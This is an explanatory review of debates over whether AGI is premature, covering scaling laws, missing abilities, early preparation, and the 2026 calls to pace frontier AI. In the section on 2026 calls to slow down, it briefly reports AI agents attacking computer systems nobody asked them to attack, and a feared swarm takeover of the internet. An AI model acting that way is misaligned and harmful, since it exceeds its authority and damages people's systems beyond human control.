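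Dreyfus's comparison of AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon shows that early success doesn't prove a method will go all the way, but it doesn't show which methods will fall short. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and people who took it as a first step towards crossing the Atlantic were right. Dreyfus expected AI to stall because the programs of his day followed explicit rules, and he thought human skill depends on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules. Neural networks learn from examples instead, so this reason doesn't automatically apply to them.

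The applied mathematician James Lighthill gave a different reason in a survey for Britain's Science Research Council, published in 1973. He blamed the field's disappointments largely on "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions at each step and has to find a plan that works. There are 10^10 plans of ten steps, and a computer that checks a million plans a second can check them all in under three hours. There are 10^20 plans of twenty steps, which would take the same computer about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could check plans only three steps longer in the same time.

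Lighthill thought programs avoided combinatorial explosion only when people supplied knowledge about the particular problem, so he saw little prospect of a general-purpose robot. Britain then cut most of its support for AI research.

Lighthill was right about blind search, but guidance can make the search far smaller. If something rules out all but two of the ten actions at each step, only about a million plans of twenty steps remain, and the same computer can check them in a second. In 1973 people had to write that guidance by hand, and Lighthill was wrong to think this was the only way to get it. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned much of its guidance from games, and its successor AlphaZero learned from playing against itself. Still, AlphaGo came more than forty years later, so "too early" was a fair verdict on the methods Lighthill saw.

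Melanie Mitchell updated the case in a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, which describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. One, which Dreyfus had identified, is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Another is the assumption that what people find easy will be easy for machines, which ignores Moravec's paradox. A third is to be misled by "wishful mnemonics", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for naming a program or test after the human ability people hope it captures. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may not understand what it reads. The last is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't depend on a body, emotions or culture.

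Avoiding these mistakes removes bad reasons for expecting AGI soon but doesn't give a reason to expect it late. Mitchell's point about the continuum applies best to systems such as chess programs. LLMs already attempt a very wide range of tasks, so a critic has to say which abilities they lack and why continuing the same approach won't provide them.

### Learning that lasts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in October 2025 that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, had been harsher a month earlier, calling LLMs a dead end. He argues that an LLM learns what people would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts, and keeps learning all its life. Yet advocates of scaling often quote his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argued that general methods that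 exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

A lack of continual learning would be most obvious in a job. A new employee makes fewer mistakes after six months, but a model with frozen parameters starts each task in the same state as the last, apart from any notes it can read.

Developers can't simply keep training a model, because new training can erase what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 by teaching a small network to add one to single digits and then teaching it to add two. The network forgot how to add one as it learned to add two, because the new training changed the connections that stored the old answers. Mixing old examples in with the new ones reduces the forgetting, but every update then requires more computation.

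So far developers have mostly worked around the problem with written notes and longer prompts. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3's games when software preserved its earlier reasoning, so records can help a great deal within one task. Reinforcement learning also provides some of what Sutton wants, but it normally stops before release. The critics' case is stronger here than for any other ability they say is missing.

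### Learning from few examples

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. The amount of text they need gives some idea of the gap. A child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by about age twelve, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on similar amounts of text. DeepMind trained its 2022 model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than ten thousand times as much.

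The comparison is a little unfair. Children also learn from sights and sounds, they start with a brain that evolution shaped, and no child knows as much about as many subjects as an LLM does. After training, a model can learn some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and Astra usually needed fewer moves than the median person in ARC Prize's games. The initial training is the wasteful part, and this matters mainly where trillions of tokens don't exist, for example on a rare disease or how one particular factory operates.

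### A model of the world

LeCun thinks the main thing missing is a "world model", a component that predicts what will happen after each possible action so that a system can compare actions before it takes one. He thinks text alone contains too little information to build a world model. In 2022 he said he expected that no language model, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody bothers to write this down. Within two years, chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves.

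Researchers have looked for more direct evidence that models have a coherent picture of the world, because one right answer doesn't prove it. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a small network formed a model of the board in the game Othello when they trained it only to predict legal moves, without showing it a board. They could tell which squares each player held from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predictions changed to match the altered board.

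Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024, when they trained a transformer on taxi routes through New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers contained physically impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. A system can therefore predict well in familiar conditions even if its world model fails when those conditions change slightly.

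LeCun's alternative has also made progress. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model he helped to develop, learned from more than a million hours of video to predict how an abstract summary of a scene will change. After training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm, such as picking things up and putting them down, with objects and in rooms it had not seen before. These results suggest that people who think an idea is missing can do useful work on it now.

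### Reasoning over many steps

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't reason reliably beyond the kind of examples they were trained on. LeCun makes a related argument that errors accumulate as a model's output gets longer. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and mistakes are independent and can't be corrected, it completes 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time (0.99^100). For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

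In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published evidence that seemed to support both men. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models that reason at length, using puzzles whose size the researchers could increase. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. For *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. Models did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy collapsed to almost zero. Near that size they wrote shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

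Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test partly measured the wrong thing, because the models had to print every move and the largest puzzles hit limits on answer length. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves, models solved Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs. He also showed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so failing them did not show a weakness in the model.

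Those corrections were good, but they don't explain everything. One model could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11, so the length of the solution can't be why it failed. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of the larger river-crossing puzzles. Marcus added that computer programs have solved the Tower of Hanoi since the 1950s, so an advanced AI should be able to solve it too.

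LeCun's calculation fails for a different reason, which is that a model can notice a mistake and correct it. OpenAI's computer-checked proofs of open mathematical problems are long chains in which every step has to be valid, and models could not have produced them if errors were permanent. However, the proof checker shows the model where a step fails. Nothing similar checks a legal strategy or a plan for a school, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that models can reason reliably about those.

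### The scaling reply

Advocates of scaling answer that developers don't need a new idea for each gap, because training larger models on more data has closed earlier gaps. GPT-3, for instance, could learn new tasks from examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Most AI researchers in a 2025 survey, however, doubted that scaling present methods would be enough for AGI.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and published a formula in 2022 that predicts how well a model will do at predicting text:

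L = E + A/N^*a* + B/D^*b*

L is the loss, or average penalty per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. They measured loss with natural logarithms, so one unit equals about 1.44 bits. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because even a perfect predictor can't determine whether a writer will choose "big" or "large".

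Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

- The parameter term is 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 406.4 / 4,870 ≈ 0.083.
- The data term is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 410.7 / 2,520 ≈ 0.163.
- The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

At a loss of 1.94, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation.

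| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation, relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.12 and the next by only 0.06, which is what people mean by diminishing returns. Data may also run short. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and training at the scale in the last row of the table would use nearly half of that. The formula's exact constants are open to dispute. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it in 2024 and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, but their curve also flattens.

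The formula supports the advocates' case in one respect, because models improved smoothly across a huge range of sizes and small reductions in loss can matter a lot. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much computation as Chinchilla but split it poorly between model size and training data, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, which is 0.06 worse than Chinchilla's before rounding. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

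### Why lower loss is not the same as ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, but whether an answer is right may depend on only a few of them. For example, a 1,000-token solution might depend on one crucial token. If training raises the probability of the correct token there from 10% to 90%, the model gets the problem right nine times in ten instead of one in ten. The loss on that token falls by about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022. Loss can also fall without the model solving more problems, if it gets better at predicting punctuation or house style.

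Loss also leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was first author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws.

Models with almost the same loss can score very differently on benchmarks, according to figures reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three, about 0.876, but scores only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

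The same thing happens with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, among models that predict text equally well, scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. So developers have improved their models both by making them better at predicting text and in other ways, and a slowdown in one needn't stop progress.

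The second way has limits too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth, which was based on a set of unusual programming tasks. Models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that situation. If so, reinforcement learning improves what developers train for more than general ability, as critics of present methods would expect.

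### Whether scaling has stalled

In late 2024, press reports of disappointing results from large new models persuaded many commentators that scaling had stalled. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released data in November 2026 that tested this claim. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that modern AI's intelligence comes from prediction, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence.

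The data cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki reports log-perplexity, another name for loss, again in natural logarithms. The figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94 because the text and the tokens are different.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

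Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast, according to an analysis by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the old rate, the drop from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years, and at the new rate it would take about one. Depending on how METR fits the trend, the speed-up ranges from about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

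The people who said scaling had stalled were roughly right about OpenAI's pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. Those who concluded that AI would stop improving were wrong, and since early 2026 the claim that scaling has stalled has been wrong about pretraining as well.

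It is less clear why the loss began to fall so quickly. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's loss curve fits this explanation fairly well. It also seems to steepen in 2026, but less clearly, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then, as Techkoll reports. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss may not keep falling so quickly.

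The chart also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scaling, because it plots loss against dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on LLMs, asks for the same plot against the computation used in training. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, and that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power. New ideas do matter, as the critics say, but ordinary work at the laboratories is producing at least some of them.

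The measurement is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o. If the newer models use fewer and longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the flat years would look flatter than they were.

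Measures of ability have not shown a matching sevenfold acceleration. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, so benchmark scores can rise while loss hardly changes, or loss can change while scores hardly move. The largest recent change in OpenAI's scores came earlier, in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled that year, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025.

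Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. But as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked after seeing the chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A falling loss is therefore good evidence that models will improve, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular gap will close. Continual learning is the clearest example. A model with a loss of 0.70 might make much better use of its notes, but if developers freeze its parameters before release, it still won't be able to learn in the way Sutton has in mind.

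### The AGI researchers' own reply

Long before LLMs became prominent, Wang and Goertzel answered the objection that it was too early to build AGI. They held that researchers could work on general intelligence directly, without waiting for specialists to finish the parts. Wang suspects that these parts are aspects of one mechanism.

They are not defending LLMs. LLMs only partly fit Wang's definition of intelligence, and Goertzel argued in 2023 that they would not become AGI by themselves but could be useful components of a larger system. Peter Voss, who wrote in 2002 that practical AGI needed only the right design, also thinks LLMs are not that design.

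These researchers can therefore accept both premises of the prematurity argument, at least if "present methods" means LLMs, and still reject its conclusion. If essential ideas are missing and LLMs won't supply them, that is a reason for more people to work on alternatives. LeCun and Sutton also favor working on alternatives. LeCun left Meta to found a company that develops world models, and Sutton joined Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's start-up to build AGI.

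The early AGI projects had modest results, which is a good reason to be cautious about any one design but not to delay work on AGI. Researchers working on translation and speech didn't wait, and their work led to LLMs, though they could not have known it would.

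## Whether it is too early to prepare for AGI

Someone can think AGI is fifty years away and still want people to start preparing for it this year. Preparation includes research on keeping very capable systems under control, new laws, and agreements between companies or countries. Its urgency depends on how long this work takes as well as on when AGI arrives, so doubts about present methods aren't enough to show that it is too early to start.

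### The case for waiting

In 2008 the president of the AAAI, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel of leading researchers to discuss the long-term effects of AI. Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman thought the biologists' situation had been much more urgent, because molecular biology was moving fast, while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

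The panel supported some early preparation. Its members wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and defensive research on malicious software that learns about its victims, although Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack. Selman recalls in his *Intelligence Explosion* slides that the panel saw no great urgency, but that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

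Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni both sat on that panel, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, and both later made well-known arguments for waiting. Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he was interviewed in February 2015 for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but it was so far away he didn't know how to work on it productively.

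Ng's comparison combines two reasons for waiting, that the problem is remote and that nobody can yet do anything useful about it. It also assumes that the problem would develop slowly and visibly, which may not be true of AGI. A Martian population would grow over generations, and the settlers could count themselves and act once the numbers began to worry them. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, instead compared the situation to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

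In March 2016 the AAAI sent 193 of its fellows a one-question survey on behalf of Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. It asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat.

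In their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe point out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They ask whether we should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away. Etzioni answered that statements about AI risk should rest on data, but his data were about dates, and a distant risk can still be serious.

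### Rutherford, Szilard and the technologies that never came

Dafoe and Russell also warn against trusting experts who dismiss a technology. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom struck by one neutron releases two, which can strike two more atoms, and so on.

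People remember the story because Rutherford was wrong. Physicists also dismissed cold fusion after two chemists announced it in 1989, and they have been right so far. Ng mentions it in *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?* as a field in which overoptimistic hopes have failed repeatedly. To learn how often dismissed technologies arrive, somebody would have to list dismissals without knowing how they turned out, then count how many of the technologies arrived. A few famous errors can't establish that rate, but they do show that an expert's confidence isn't enough to make the chance of early arrival negligible.

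Szilard's behaviour is a better argument for preparing early. In 1933 he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and the first reactor did not run until December 1942. Before then, he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in 1939 he urged other physicists not to publish related results. A French team published anyway. But Szilard had a definite mechanism to worry about, which Ng would say AI researchers lacked in 2015.

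### Why there may be no agreed signal

Waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near could avoid wasted effort, but Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such sign will come. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five never reported it.

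Yudkowsky thinks each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were alarmed. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of fire. He expects signs of AGI to resemble smoke, because people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

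Yudkowsky adds that even the inventors often don't see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people have also said "decades away" and been right. He argues that both situations feel the same to the expert, who in either case doesn't see how to do it. That feeling is therefore poor evidence of whether AGI is near or far off.

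At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them, and the other named a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. He took their hesitation to mean that they had no model of progress behind their confident claims that AGI was decades away.

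Etzioni later proposed his own signals, which he called canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, an online summary, lists fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, limited versions of the Turing Test such as Winograd schemas, and programs that formulate their own learning problems. Language models now do well on Winograd schemas, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but people still disagree about whether AGI is near, as Yudkowsky predicted.

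But people can act without an alarm. Many researchers changed their minds as perception improved, and others after particular incidents. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against waiting until everyone agrees than against doing more as the evidence grows.

### Working out when to start

Szilard recalled a 1939 conversation in which Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

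A simple calculation makes Rabi's point more precise:

latest start = arrival date − preparation time

Some advocates of early work have long believed that preparing for AGI would take a lot of time. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but argued that work should begin anyway because good results would take several decades of research and coordination.

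Nobody knows the arrival date, so the calculation needs probabilities for different dates. We can get rough ones from Etzioni's survey by treating the share of fellows who chose each answer as its probability. Suppose preparation takes 15 years and the 7.5% is spread evenly over 2026 to 2041, or 0.5% a year. Someone in 2016 could then compare starting immediately with waiting ten years.

| Arrival of superintelligence | Chance | Start in 2016, ready in 2031 | Start in 2026, ready in 2041 |
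|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2031 | 2.5% | Too late | Too late |
| 2031 to 2041 | 5% | In time | Too late |
| After 2041 | 67.5% | In time | In time |
| Never | 25% | Not needed | Not needed |

Waiting until 2026 to prepare, rather than starting ten years earlier, triples the chance of being caught unprepared, from 2.5% to 7.5%. Someone who planned around the typical fellow's answer would see no reason to start sooner, because that fellow expected superintelligence after 2041. The two plans differ in only one row, which has a 5% chance. If preparation would prevent a loss of $100 billion, starting ten years earlier was worth up to 5% of that, or $5 billion.

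Whether it is too early to prepare depends on how long preparation takes. If it takes five years, someone who starts in 2021 is ready by 2026, before any of the fellows expected superintelligence, so there was no hurry in 2016. People who disagree about whether to start preparing may therefore agree about when AGI will arrive.

### When early work is wasted or too costly

The $5 billion figure holds only if early work is certain to be useful. If research done in 2016 has a one in ten chance of applying to the systems eventually built, starting early is worth $500 million. The possibility that early research won't apply is the stronger half of Ng's argument, and one cannot rebut it by forecasting when AGI will arrive.

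Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down AI development "made little sense" in 2023, when some people were calling for a pause. He argues that nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment risks felt like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

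Some early safety work proved useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Shane Legg, wanted a safer way to give a system goals that are hard to write down. They used predictions of what people would prefer as the reward, and developers later did the same to turn language models into chatbots. About 900 human comparisons between pairs of short clips were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Other safety researchers studied idealised agents with precisely written goals, and those agents are much less like today's models than the systems Christiano's team trained.

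Some ways of preparing also have much larger downsides than others. A small research programme costs little if AGI never comes, while a general pause would delay new medicines and other benefits for everyone. It makes sense to begin with cheap measures that would be useful in many futures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict slow change in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", also favour policies that make society more resilient whatever happens.

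A small chance is also a poor reason to act when nobody has any basis for the number. Anyone can imagine a disaster so large that even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to justify any expense. The 5% in the table at least comes from answers by people who knew the field, though many of them probably gave the question little thought.

### Whether AGI distracts from present harms

Preparing for AGI could also draw attention away from more immediate problems. In 2017 Ng said that hype about evil AI was covering up the much more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford GSB, 2017). In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

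Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

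The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI's capacity to cause present harms 0.18 points higher than the control group did. In the second, ratings of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This looked like distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for the number of tests, and there was no such fall in the third experiment, which had more people. Participants in every group there considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

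These experiments are good tests of what readers worry about shortly after seeing some headlines, but they can't show what happens over years or to budgets. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also notes that the result doesn't settle how institutions set agendas and allocate money.

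*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at public debate and policy and finds little support for the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Attention to present harms has held steady or grown while discussion of existential risk has increased. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because attention to present harms might have grown faster if existential risk had been discussed less.

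### The 2026 calls to slow down

By 2026 many people who build frontier AI thought it was late to prepare. On July 28, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

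The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, which is a reason to prepare early. Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments will have to cooperate, and that it will be too late to arrange cooperation once they need it.

Amodei, who signed the letter, went further in September and called for slower progress now. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

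The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months from proposal, in April 2021, to entry into force. If he is right, a law that took as long would have had to be proposed between late 2023 and the spring of 2024 to be in force in time. Even if a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, as Amodei believes, that year was about the right time to start drafting laws.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also limit how quickly AI can improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI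 first.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance through requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. Sacks had told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He thinks laboratories are free to slow down by themselves and that product liability should discipline them, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

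Critics who warn of regulatory capture object to who writes the rules, and they can still think rules are urgent. Karpf (2026) holds both views in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He calls an unregulated race between a few companies a recipe for the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting Amodei set the pace when Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Sacks's alternative doesn't depend on forecasting AGI, because courts would deal with harms as they occur, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. It works less well for the largest harms. Amodei thinks a hostile swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which could bankrupt the company responsible and leave most victims without compensation. Government approval could stop a dangerous model before it does damage, but it would also delay safe models, and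 officials would need to know what to test for.

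## Whether AGI is hype

Some critics agree with Sacks that fears about AI are exaggerated, though they want far stricter regulation than he does. They think the promises are exaggerated too, and that AI companies spread both to attract money.

People often use "hype" just as an insult, so the charge needs a definition that evidence can test. A claim about AGI is hype if people state it more confidently than the evidence at the time supports, and if it keeps circulating because belief in it brings someone money, attention or power. It doesn't matter whether the claim later comes true. A man who promises to win at roulette is exaggerating even if he wins, and a careful forecast can be wrong without being hype. Critics of AGI usually add that the term "AGI" is too vague for anyone to prove the claims false.

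| Part of the charge | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about AGI go beyond the evidence | Specific, dated claims keep turning out too optimistic | Progress matches or beats such claims |
| The people who make them profit from belief | What they say changes with what they stand to gain | They say it at a cost to themselves, and people with nothing to gain agree |
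| Vagueness protects the claims from refutation | Speakers change the definition when someone challenges them | Speakers set a threshold in advance and let others judge |

### What people use AGI to justify

Sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", call AGI a "vague signifier" in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the people who give them. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", and Ilya Sutskever used to lead OpenAI's staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

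Hanna and Bender are more interested in what belief in AGI does. They think it makes a program that predicts words look able to repair social services or stop climate change, and helps executives avoid accountability for the money they raise. They also say that promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. (The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the promises had limited power there.)

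Their best example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, discusses this remark in a 2025 chapter on the mythology of AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and observes that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how those fixes would work.

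Schmidt's argument requires AGI to arrive in time and to discover something useful that people don't already know. Governments and companies would then have to act on the discovery, and the AI Now Institute points out that political will and international cooperation are what is already lacking. Even perfect test scores would not be evidence that governments and companies would act. The charge that claims about AGI go beyond the evidence is therefore strongest against promises about what it will do for society.

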